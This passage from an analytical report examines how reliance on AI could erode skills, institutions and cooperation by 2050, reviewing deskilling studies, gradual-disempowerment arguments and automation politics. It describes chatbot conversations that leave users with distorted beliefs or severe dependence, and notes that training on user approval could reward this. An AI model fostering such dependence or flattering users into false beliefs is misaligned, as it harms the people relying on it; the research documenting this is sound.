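Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people also gave up more often. After getting answers in seconds, people may find ordinary effort unusually tiring, and people who never struggle alone may not find out what they can do. Either would help explain how lost skill leads to more delegation, and so to further loss of skill. The trials don't test whether people delegate more, however, because participants who skipped a problem had no AI to turn to. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test came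 immediately afterwards, so the effect might have vanished by the next morning. Even if it lasts, results from such short sessions can't be extrapolated to 24 years.

Liu and colleagues cite two longer studies. In a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), high-school pupils practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A version that guided pupils instead of simply answering removed part of the harm. Barcaui (2025) found a lasting loss of performance among undergraduates after coursework with AI.

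The tutor result gives a serious reason to doubt any scenario in which deskilling is inevitable. If better design can protect learning, the skill of recruits in 2050 depends on choices that schools and software companies haven't made yet. But people may not choose the better design. Most participants in the second fractions trial went straight for the answers, and a company that withholds answers has to compete with companies that provide them.

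### Doctors who already had the skill

Endoscopists provide the best test so far of whether trained professionals lose a skill. In a colonoscopy they look for growths in the bowel, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. Growths called adenomas can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

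*Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused the drop, roughly one in five examinations that would have found an adenoma no longer did. But the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

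Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
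|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the temporary improvement in the less experienced group. Between the first phase and the last, six of the 13 got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI. If so, this kind of dependence is fairly easy to reverse, at least after months of exposure.

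There are other explanations. The experienced Norwegians got no measurable benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it. The trial was also too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced group, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the final phase. By then, the less experienced doctors had been in the study for almost two years on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling.

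Training with AI might even make doctors better. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with the software did better in their later examinations, though the study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists. Taken together, the evidence leaves it uncertain whether the model's effect on recruits should be positive or negative. It neither confirms nor refutes an annual rate of 5% for veterans, so a builder should also try zero.

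### Relying on AI to get through the day

Some people depend on AI for decisions unrelated to work. Sharma and colleagues used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. (Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.) The researchers rated reliance as moderate if the user had difficulty functioning without the AI and severe if the user could not function without it. In the severe cases, users asked the AI what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running out of messages.

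Severe reliance appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues assume for a large chatbot, that rate would mean over 10,000 such conversations daily. Many of these users had also dismissed the alternatives, saying that therapy had never worked or that their families would be no use. On Emerson's account, they depend on the AI partly because they believe they have nowhere else to go, whether or not they are right.

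Sharma and colleagues mainly looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that they could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. The most common severe kind was potential for false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. They found clear signs of actual harm less often. In 0.048% of conversations users had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted in a way they appeared to regret.

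Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation, so a company that trains its models on user approval could unintentionally encourage the pattern. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in the feedback that users submitted. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but one possibility is that the mix of people who leave feedback changed.

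A week of transcripts is weak evidence of whether AI causes reliance. Someone who could barely cope before using a chatbot would look the same in the transcripts as someone the chatbot had made helpless. Finding out which is more common would take a study that follows the same people for years.

### Why organisations cut their fallbacks

The invented clinic can lose its fallback even if every radiologist keeps her skills, because it can dismiss the radiologists. Suppose it spends £200,000 a year on two spare readers who would take over if the machine failed. A serious failure happens once in 20 years and, without the spare readers, costs the clinic £2 million in lost fees, or £100,000 a year on average. The manager therefore saves money by letting them go. But each failure also does £3 million of harm to patients, which the clinic doesn't pay for. Including that harm, failures cost an average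 of £250,000 a year, so the readers were worth keeping.

The problem in this example arises without anyone being careless, because the clinic pays for the fallback while its patients get most of the benefit. It gets worse if each clinic assumes it could borrow staff from its neighbours in an emergency, since they may all then cut their spare readers.

Competition adds to the pressure to automate. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to those that hand more decisions to AI. They also point out that the damage can begin before a machine can do the job. If students and hospitals expect AI to read scans in ten years, fewer students will train as radiologists now and hospitals will pay for fewer training places. The resulting shortage makes automation more necessary. In the model, this would reduce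 the number of recruits as well as their skill.

Once an organisation has cut the spare readers who could work without the machine, switching it off becomes much more expensive, and the machine looks more essential in the next year's budget. This seems likely, but it rests on reasoning about incentives. Testing it would require evidence on how many organisations have cut such staff and how long they would take to replace them.

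### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues' larger argument is about dependence in the opposite direction, and what happens when institutions no longer depend on people. In Emerson's terms, citizens lose power over a government that can manage without them, and the government has less reason to give them what they want. The same would apply to workers and their employers.

Kulveit and colleagues start with the economy. Firms pay workers because they need them, and workers spend the money on things they want. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending now accounts for about 70%. If AI systems do most of the work more cheaply, less money reaches workers, and firms have less reason to produce what workers want. Rising pay would not be a reliable sign of safety, because in one of their simplified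 projections wages grow at first and then collapse before machines can do every task.

Culture also depends on people, because ideas have always needed human minds to keep and spread them. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could weaken that limit. They can also offer endless patience and affection, which gives people a reason to let them into their lives.

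The state needs people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff its offices. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay carrying out orders. If AI supplied most of the revenue, surveillance and administration, a government could ignore its citizens at less risk to itself. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and have less need to bargain with taxpayers.

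Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may fail to correct one another. If people lose their wages, for example, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them for revenue. Firms that profit from automation would also have the money to influence both the law and public opinion.

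They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run activities can outbid them. A survey asking people how well they live would detect only absolute disempowerment.

The whole argument holds only if AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly all mental work. Labour's share of output stayed near 60% through a century of mechanisation, so machines can evidently take over many tasks without making workers unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines did narrow jobs and left people free to move to more complicated ones, whereas AI could do those too. They may be right, but the history of earlier machines can't confirm it. Norway also weakens the comparison with oil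 states. It became rich from oil and stayed democratic, perhaps because its institutions were already strong, and many of the countries that will adopt AI first have strong institutions too.

The distinction between the two kinds of dependence is useful for a scenario. A society could be unable to run its hospitals without AI while its government still needed its taxpayers. People would then be vulnerable to an outage but would keep the power to do something about it.

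### Sahoo's chain to 2049

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, concentrates on government and sets the result around 2049, in a world that already has artificial general intelligence. The chain runs as follows:

1. AI systems select and amplify information that holds attention, so visible crises crowd out slow dangers.
2. Governments need to react quickly. Human deliberation looks like an expensive delay, and they let AI systems allocate more of the money.
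3. Experts in prevention leave or move to emergency work, and governments lose the ability to question what the AI systems recommend.
4. The systems go on pursuing the values that people gave them decades earlier, and nobody has the expertise to change them.
5. Elections continue, but representatives mostly approve decisions that AI systems have already made.

Sahoo expresses the loss of expertise as an equation. If $C_t$ is the capacity of people to contest and change AI recommendations in year $t$, then

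$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha u_t),$$

where $D_t$ is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and $u_t$ is 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets $\delta$ at 8% and $\alpha$ at 9%. With full delegation and no use, capacity therefore shrinks by 17% a year and is down to about 6% after 15 years.

At these rates, capacity in Sahoo's simulations takes 15 to 20 years to fall below the level at which rebuilding is feasible. It takes 40 to 50 years at slower rates of 3% and 2%, and 8 to 12 years at faster rates of 15% each. At full delegation, the slow case loses 5% of capacity a year, the same rate at which unpractised skill declines in the radiologist model. In a mid-century scenario where capacity crosses the threshold in 2049, a government would have to start delegating heavily in about 2031 at the middle rates, but by 2009 at the slow ones.

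The equation has no term that lets capacity grow. In the model, people never retrain and no government ever hires, so capacity can only fall or stand still. If it keeps falling, it must eventually cross any threshold above zero. Sahoo regards the threshold as a robust finding because it appears in all three cases, but the simulations show only how fast capacity crosses it under these assumptions, and they can't show that recovery is impossible.

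The evidence for the rates is also weak. Sahoo cites studies in which people's accuracy in correcting AI fell by 10–15% per month, then treats this as support for a loss of 10–15% per year. A loss of 10% every month would compound to about 72% in a year. Sahoo also says capability fell by 8% a year after the privatisation of British prisons, but the work cited for this dates from 1989, and Britain's first modern private prison opened in 1992.

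Sahoo's historical test has similar problems. By Sahoo's count, US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after inflation, and from 86% of all federal spending to 52%. The percentages can't be right, since the federal government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007. Even if the drop in dollars is correct, AI had little to do with it. The drop could illustrate how a crisis draws money away from prevention, but it isn't evidence of what happens when governments delegate to machines.

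The chain is still useful as a list of steps to check. A researcher could measure how often officials overrule an AI recommendation, or how long experts in prevention stay in their jobs, as Sahoo proposes. The numbers should not go into a forecast.

### What can be undone

A person who stops using a machine can probably recover a good deal of skill, if the Norwegian endoscopists are typical. An organisation can recover too, as long as it still has people who know the work and can teach it. If careers last 40 years, 40% of the 2026 workforce would still be working in 2050 and none in 2066. Textbooks and old scans would survive, so a later generation could relearn the skill, but more slowly and with more mistakes.

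Keeping a skill takes much less effort than rebuilding it. In the model, a radiologist keeps 79% of her skill if she works by hand 80% of the time, but that would lose most of the benefit of having a machine. She could instead practise on old scans with a known diagnosis while the machine reads the new ones. Sahoo similarly recommends that governments protect budgets for prevention and require people to deliberate on certain important decisions, even if an AI system would be quicker. These measures look wasteful in any year when nothing goes wrong, so organisations under pressure tend to drop them.

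Lock-in sets in when reversing the choice would mean losing more than most actors will accept. A clinic that gives up its machine reads 70 scans a day while its neighbour reads 140, so it is unlikely to give it up alone. A government could require all the clinics in a country to act together, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value such a rule sacrifices, the more firms will try to get round it, and that countries which hold back may fall behind those that don't. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies would also have reason to leave things as they are.

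None of this alone makes heavy delegation permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that people are permanently disempowered only when they have also lost every realistic way of restoring their influence. Until then, they may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the machine, and institutions that can revise the arrangement, though they can lose one of these and keep the others. For example, a hospital may have the legal right to drop the machine's supplier but be unable to do so because training enough people to replace the machine would take ten years.

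## Working out how rivalry between people grows

People in an automated society can become rivals or even enemies when none of them would be helpless without a machine. Automation can take income and standing from some people, who then blame others for the loss. It can also make most goods cheap and leave people competing for the few things that machines can't produce more of. People can also come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that anyone else's gain is their loss.

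Lost income and competition for status are alternatives to dependence as explanations for the rise in hostility. If they explain nearly all of it, the claim about 2050 will be false, because it requires dependence to account for at least a third of the rise.

### Unequal gains and misplaced blame

Suppose a town has 100 factory workers who each earn £30,000 a year. After robots arrive, 60 of them keep their jobs and earn £45,000, while the other 40 find work that pays £20,000. Average pay has risen to £35,000, which makes the town look better off, but 40 workers have lost a third of their income.

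In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) tried to avoid being misled by averages like this one. Comparing whole regions would mix the winners with the losers, so they estimated each person's exposure to robots in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. For each voter, they combined the jobs that such a person would probably have held before automation, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was adopting robots. Using the older job market makes sense because a welder who lost his job to a robot may now drive a taxi, and his current job would not show that he had been exposed.

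People more exposed to automation tended to support the radical right more. The link remained when Anelli and colleagues took account of nativism, threats to status, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. In an earlier working paper, *We Were The Robots* (2019), they used the pace of robot adoption in other countries to isolate changes that domestic politics was unlikely to have caused. People more exposed to automation reported worse economic conditions and well-being, less satisfaction with democracy and less confidence that they could influence politics.

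This is fairly strong evidence that automation changes how people vote, but weaker evidence that it makes them hostile. People support radical-right parties for several reasons, and the link remains after controlling for nativism, so it probably doesn't run only through dislike of foreigners. The researchers told PsyPost that automation is one cause among many (*Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*). Stanig suspects that distress turned people to the right partly because labour unions had declined. If he is right, the same automation could have different political effects where unions are strong.

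Government policy could matter as much as unions. In the invented town, the winners gain £900,000 a year in total and the losers lose £400,000. A tax on the winners could therefore cover every loss and still leave the winners £500,000 ahead. Colantone similarly told Bocconi University, his employer, that firms that adopt robots tend to be successful and produce resources that could pay for redistribution. But this only works if the money reaches the losers, which never happens in the Millennium Project's "Turmoil" scenario.

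People can also blame others who did little to cause the loss. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants. In American and European data from 1986 to 2017, people who worried more about automation also had more negative attitudes toward immigrants. In an experiment where participants chose employees to lay off, they laid off a greater percentage of immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was restructuring, according to *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* (Association for Psychological Science).

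Gamez-Djokic and Waytz proposed two explanations. Automation may make people feel that immigrants threaten their jobs and money, which psychologists call a realistic threat. It may also make them feel that their values are under attack, a symbolic threat. The Association for Psychological Science explains that machines can challenge a work ethic that prizes hard work and self-reliance, and people may then become more protective of their whole way of life.

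The layoff experiment comes closer to testing hostility than voting data do, because participants had to decide who would suffer, but the decision was hypothetical and they had nothing at stake. The broader pattern of blame is hard to justify economically. *Misattributed blame* argues that trade, immigration and offshoring do not explain most of the affected workers' difficulties, and cites research that found large job and wage losses in areas with more robots. A scenario therefore needs to specify whom people blame as well as who loses. Workers who blame the owners of the machines might demand a share of the profits, which could reduce inequality. If they blame immigrants instead and the border is closed, inequality would stay much the same.

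### Whether AI follows the same pattern

Industrial robots mostly replaced factory workers, whereas AI can also do office work. Studies of its political effects have had conflicting results. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* compares patents with the tasks in each occupation to estimate how much of the work AI could do. Across 26 European countries, people in more exposed occupations were more likely to support the radical right. The survey responses were collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so few of these people could have been reacting to chatbots.

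*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preprint on western Europe, finds the opposite. In its data, workers in occupations exposed to AI were less likely to support the populist right or the left and more likely to support the mainstream right. They also wanted less redistribution. The preprint's explanation is that many exposed workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid.

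In their draft paper *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (2025), Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues compare US counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections to see how AI job creation affected voting. They measured the number of vacancies per unemployed person and how much of it came from AI jobs. An increase of one standard deviation in the AI part, which they equate with a rise of about 0.1% in the share of AI vacancies, raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 percentage points, and by about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas. They attribute this partly to moderate voters who rewarded the government for a better local economy, and partly to educated, left-leaning workers who moved in for the jobs.

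An effect that large from such a small change in vacancies needs replication before anyone relies on it. The Democrats also held the presidency at the time, so votes for them could have been votes for the party in power. But the basic argument is sensible, because people who gain from a technology have less reason to look for someone to blame. Antoniades and colleagues note that there was still no systematic evidence of widespread job losses from AI when they wrote.

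Much of the disagreement may come from the word "exposure", which refers to what AI could do in an occupation and not to who benefits. A translator who has lost her clients and a programmer who now earns twice as much both count as exposed. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports a survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight countries. About a third saw generative AI as an opportunity for their jobs, a third as a threat, and a third as both.

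Fear of job losses can have effects even before the losses arrive. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) reports experiments in the United States and Britain. Participants who read that AI replaces jobs expressed significantly less trust in democratic institutions, according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. A scenario would need a further step to get from distrust of democratic institutions to distrust of neighbours. The experiments also measured reactions to a short text, so they can't show how people would feel after ten years without work.

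The robot studies are probably a better guide to 2050 if AI mainly replaces workers, and the studies of AI-related jobs if it mainly makes workers more valuable. Nobody yet knows which will happen, so a scenario builder should write both versions.

### Competition for what machines can't multiply

People would still compete with each other in a society that shared the gains equally. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch distinguished material goods, which an economy can produce in greater quantities, from positional goods, whose value depends on having more or better ones than other people. Competing for positional goods can leave everyone no better off, as when a whole crowd stands on tiptoe to see. If machines gave every household a good car, households could still compete for the best view in town, and people could still compete to be mayor.

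The economist Gordon Tullock devised a simple model of such contests. Several rivals spend money to win a prize worth $V$, and each rival's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. If one rival spends $x$ and the others together spend $X$, that rival can expect to gain

$$V\,\frac{x}{x+X} - x.$$

It pays to keep spending until another pound adds only one pound to the expected prize. If all $n$ rivals are equal and reason in this way, each spends

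$$x = V\,\frac{n-1}{n^2}.$$

For a prize worth 100, the results are as follows:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Each can expect to gain, after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As the number of rivals grows, each spends less, but their total spending rises. Ten rivals spend a total of 90 competing for a prize of 100. They would all be better off if they agreed to spend less, but the agreement would be hard to keep. Suppose two rivals promise to spend only 5 each, giving each an expected gain of 45. If one of them secretly spends 17 instead, her expected gain rises to about 60.

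Automation could change this contest in several ways. If people become richer and already have all the goods they want, they may be willing to pay more for the same house by the sea. When the prize is worth 200 to each of two rivals, they spend 100 between them. If machines eliminate most other careers, more people may compete for the remaining desirable posts. In the model, going from two candidates to ten raises the waste from 50 to 90, even though the post is no better.

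Making effort cheaper doesn't reduce the waste. Suppose each rival pays people to write letters of recommendation, and AI halves the cost of a letter. Each rival will then buy twice as many letters for the same total amount, and nobody's chances will improve. Recruiters may have seen something similar since applicants began using chatbots to write job applications.

Unequal access to machines can reduce how much rivals spend. If one of two rivals has software that makes each pound it spends as effective as nine of the other's, both spend only 9, and the total falls from 50 to 18. The advantaged rival wins 90% of the time. Less is wasted because the weaker side has largely given up, but the contest may also have become more hateful, since the loser can reasonably complain that it was rigged, so the amount people spend on a contest is a poor guide to how they feel about one another.

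The model has other limits. It treats all spending as waste, but a student who works hard for a scarce university place may learn something useful, and money paid for a plot of land goes to the seller. It also assumes that everyone wants the same prize, but people can create new kinds of status, and someone who will never be mayor may be the best chess player in town. Planners can also increase the supply of some positional goods, for example by allowing taller buildings near a beach or improving the train service to it.

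The model describes rivalry but doesn't explain hostility. Competition seems more likely to turn into ill will if the same people keep losing, if losing deprives them of something they badly need, or if they think the winners cheated. Researchers could test these hypotheses by comparing places with similar levels of competition but different rules for who wins.

### The belief that others' gains are losses

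Rivalry may depend as much on how people see a contest as on the contest itself. In the 1960s the anthropologist George Foster, who worked in rural Mexico, suggested that many societies share an "image of limited good", the belief that good things are in fixed supply and anyone who gets more must have taken it from someone else. Economists call this zero-sum thinking.

In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) measured zero-sum thinking in a survey of 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023. Participants rated how far they agreed that gains for one ethnic group, one income class or people without American citizenship generally come at the expense of others, and that one country's gain from trade is generally the other's loss. People who agreed with one of these four statements tended to agree with the rest, with correlations between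 0.29 and 0.57. Chinoy and colleagues combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

People with higher scores were more likely to support redistribution from rich to poor, affirmative action for women and African Americans, and restrictions on immigration. For redistribution, race and immigration, the links shrank by about half when Chinoy and colleagues removed the index statement most similar to the policy. Zero-sum thinking was somewhat more common among Democrats, but the most zero-sum quarter of Democrats voted for Donald Trump in 2016 at a disproportionately high rate.

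Selfishness and hostility don't fully explain these results. Zero-sum thinking predicted support for redistribution at least as strongly among people with high incomes, who would pay for it, as among the poor. A person who believes the rich got their money at others' expense may think it fair to give some of it back. Zero-sum thinking is most clearly linked to hostility towards immigrants. In the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, people who think that others get rich only at someone's expense are more likely to say they don't want immigrants as neighbours.

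Zero-sum thinking comes partly from people's own experience and their family history. Americans whose families had risen in relative income over the previous three generations scored lower on the index. So did immigrants, their children and their grandchildren, though the link weakened with each generation. Black Americans whose ancestors had been enslaved scored higher than other Black Americans. Under slavery, one side's gain was the other's loss, so descendants may have inherited a belief that was accurate at the time. Chinoy and colleagues point out that such a belief can also outlast the conditions that produced it.

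Economic growth may weaken zero-sum thinking. Older Americans, who grew up when the incomes of the poorer half of the population were rising quickly, are less zero-sum than younger ones. Age alone could explain that difference, so Chinoy and colleagues also used the World Values Survey, which covers countries that grew at different times. People who had seen more growth in their first 20 years were less zero-sum, after allowing for their age, birth year and country.

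That is good news for anyone who expects machines to make the world rich, but the effect is small. The estimated slope is −0.372, so an extra 5 percentage points of growth every year for 20 years would lower a person's score by 0.372 × 0.05, or about 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Growth that fast would more than double an economy's size. Timing limits the effect further, because everyone aged 44 or over in 2050 has already lived through their first 20 years, and they will probably make up more than half of the adults in rich countries. If childhood is what matters, a boom in the 2030s would come too late for them.

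It also matters who gets the growth. The American comparison used the incomes of the poorer half, and a boom that went mainly to the owners of machines might do little for a child whose parents had lost their jobs. She would see other families getting richer while her own got poorer, and might reasonably conclude that the two were connected. Unequal gains in the 2030s could therefore produce more zero-sum thinking among young adults in 2050, although the surveys don't test this directly.

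Experience of mutual gain may have the opposite effect. Chinoy and colleagues cite Jha (2013), who studied South Asian cities where long-distance trade once required Hindu and Muslim merchants to cooperate. Those cities tend to have more trust and less religious conflict today.

### Robots as a common outsider

Automation could even make people friendlier by giving them someone, or something, else to compare themselves with. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, suggested that a Christian and a Muslim may seem more alike to each other when both are standing next to a robot. They tested the idea in six studies:

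| Study | Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Rated their anxiety about robots and about other groups of people | More anxiety about robots went with less prejudice |
| 2 | 323 | Read that robots were taking jobs, or that this was largely a myth | Slightly less prejudice on two measures after reading that robots were taking jobs; a third was inconclusive |
| 3 | 599 | Rated other groups as in-laws, bosses, doctors and leaders, with or without a robot to rate as well | Ratings of other groups 7.7 points higher out of 100 with the robot |
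| 4 | 729 | Gave bonuses averaging $100 in an imaginary community | Black workers got $4.67 less than white workers without robots in the community, and $1.29 less with them |
| 5 | 583 | Wrote about robot workers, a time they felt anxious, or breakfast | More identification with other groups after writing about robots, but no overall change in prejudice |
| 6 | 607 | Read about the rise of robots, or a neutral text | More identification with humanity, and ratings of other groups 5.2 points higher |

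Jackson and colleagues put the combined effect at about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small but would matter if it lasted. None of the studies measured whether it did, and they have other weaknesses. The regressions in the first study adjusted each person's answers around that person's own average, which can make two kinds of anxiety appear negatively related even if they aren't. In the third, participants may have rated people higher as sons-in-law only because they were comparing them with a humanoid robot. The fourth is more persuasive because participants had to divide money, though the money was imaginary.

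Jackson and colleagues also report evidence against their own idea. Among 37 countries, those that automated fastest over 42 years also had larger increases in open prejudice toward other groups, and rising unemployment explained part of this. A comparison between countries can't establish the cause, but this one covers real job losses over decades, so it deserves at least as much weight as online participants' reactions to a short text.

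The experiments may still be compatible with those of Gamez-Djokic and Waytz. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people draw together when they see robots as a separate group, and turn on one another when they see automation as an economic change that leaves fewer jobs. It may also matter whether people know why they lost their jobs, because those who don't may blame immigrants. On this account, a humanoid robot on the factory floor could unite the staff more easily than a software update that quietly removes half of their work. Most AI systems in a 2050 scenario are likely to be software, so it is harder to rely on them to bring people together. Once people start to disagree about the machines themselves, robots may also become another source of division.

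### Calhoun's mice

Some writers argue much more simply that abundance is dangerous, and cite the rodent colonies of John B. Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health. In his most famous experiment, Universe 25, which he began in 1968, mice lived in an enclosure where they never ran out of food. The colony grew to about 2,200 mice and then collapsed. By June 1972 only 122 were left, according to The Scientist, and they soon died too.

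Before the end, according to the history of science magazine Distillations, some female mice isolated themselves in empty compartments, and some males groomed themselves all day and took no interest in courtship or mating. Calhoun called these males "the beautiful ones". Pups rarely survived, and births eventually stopped. In earlier colonies, Calhoun had found that abnormal behaviour could spread from one animal to another, which he called the "behavioral sink".

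Calhoun was studying crowding, though this work is easy to read as a warning about a society where machines provide everything. *Escaping the Laboratory* (Ramsden and Adams, 2009) reports that he gave the rats in his early experiments everything they needed "except space". Food was plentiful in Universe 25 from the first day, even while the colony was growing, so plenty alone can't explain its later collapse. To separate the effects of plenty and crowding, an experimenter would need one colony with plenty of both food and space, and another that was as crowded as Universe 25 but had to work for its food.

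Ramsden and Adams argue that the cultural success of Calhoun's work produced a simplified version of the research. In a review of two books about Calhoun, Ings mentions that Calhoun was criticized for describing rodents in human terms. A name like "the beautiful ones" can make readers think of vain young men, but Calhoun had observed mice that groomed themselves too much.

Later research gave little support to the idea that crowding itself makes people violent or antisocial. In *Crowding and Behavior* (1975), the psychologist Jonathan Freedman reported experiments on people in small, crowded rooms and found that density alone did little harm. Unlike the mice, people can also move away, agree on rules about noise, build another floor, or decide to have fewer children.

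Even if the lesson carried over to people, it would mostly support a different scenario. The hermit females and the beautiful ones withdrew from other mice and did not attack them, which is closer to life in Forster's underground rooms than to a society of enemies. The violence in Calhoun's colonies occurred among animals that had free food but too little room, so a scenario builder who wanted to use the colonies would do better to treat them as an example of competition for scarce space.

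## Testing whether dependence causes hostility

The claim about 2050 needs dependence to cause hostility in its own right, apart from the effects of lost income and competition for status.

The main argument that dependence on machines could cause hostility starts from the idea that people cooperate partly because they need one another. A man who expects to borrow his neighbour's ladder next month has a reason to be polite to her today. If a machine can meet the same need, he has less reason to be polite. The philosopher Dan Williams makes a broad version of this argument in *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*. He expects AI to change society mainly through tools that serve people's interests too well, gradually reducing their reliance on one another. He calls his account speculative and wrote it for a general audience, so it must be made more precise before anyone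 can test it.

### How a better alternative can end cooperation

The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, provides that form. Two neighbours meet again and again, and each time both choose whether to help the other or hold back. Three payoffs matter:

- $R$, the reward, is what each gets when both help.
- $T$, the temptation, is what one gets by accepting help and giving none.
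- $P$, the punishment, is what each gets when neither helps. It is their outside option, meaning what a person can still get if cooperation with another person ends.

Suppose each neighbour helps until the other lets her down, and never helps again after that. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she puts on the next meeting compared with this one. It is lower if she is impatient or expects to move away. Helping every time is worth $R/(1-\delta)$ to her in total. Cheating brings $T$ today and $P$ at every later meeting, which is worth $T + \delta P/(1-\delta)$. Helping is at least as good as cheating if

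$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

A machine that does some of what the neighbour used to do raises $P$, so people must give more weight to the future for cooperation to hold.

| Situation | T | R | P | Lowest δ at which cooperation can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A machine replaces some of the neighbour's help | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| A machine replaces nearly all of it | 5 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.91 |
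| A machine replaces some of it and also makes working together more productive | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.50 |

Suppose two neighbours each have a $\delta$ of 0.6. Without a machine, helping is worth 7.5 to each of them and cheating 6.5, so they can go on helping. If a machine raises $P$, what each gets alone, to 2, cheating is worth 8. Both can see this, so neither ever helps, and each ends up with a total of 5. Both are worse off than they were without the machine because neither can now rely on the other.

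The last row of the table is a serious objection to any general claim that machines undermine cooperation, because the threshold can stay where it was if the machine also makes working together more rewarding. The formula shows only when cooperation can last, and people who like each other may keep helping well below the threshold.

### Favours and markets

Kranton (1996), in *Reciprocal Exchange*, modelled a similar problem with markets in place of machines. Some people in the model swap favours with one partner they know well. Others use money to buy from strangers, which gives them more variety, but they have to spend time finding someone to trade with. No court enforces the favours. Someone who refuses one loses the partnership but can then go to the market.

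The burden of doing a favour varies from day to day, and she will do it only if the burden is no greater than what she would lose by leaving. In an invented example that ignores discounting, the partnership is worth 100 to her over the years and the market is worth 40, so she will accept a burden of up to 60. If the market improves to 70, her limit falls to 30. Her partner makes the same calculation, so each can expect less help, and the partnership is then worth less than 100 to both.

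Markets also work better as more people use them, since buyers and sellers find each other faster. Each person who leaves a partnership therefore makes it a little harder for everyone else to keep theirs. Kranton shows that a society can end up relying entirely on favours or entirely on markets, depending on where it starts, and that it can get stuck with the less efficient of the two.

Machines may draw people away from exchanging favours more than markets do. In Kranton's model, a market has no value without other traders, so the first few people in a close community to switch to it have little to gain. An AI adviser doesn't have this barrier, because it works as well for its first user in a village as for its hundredth.

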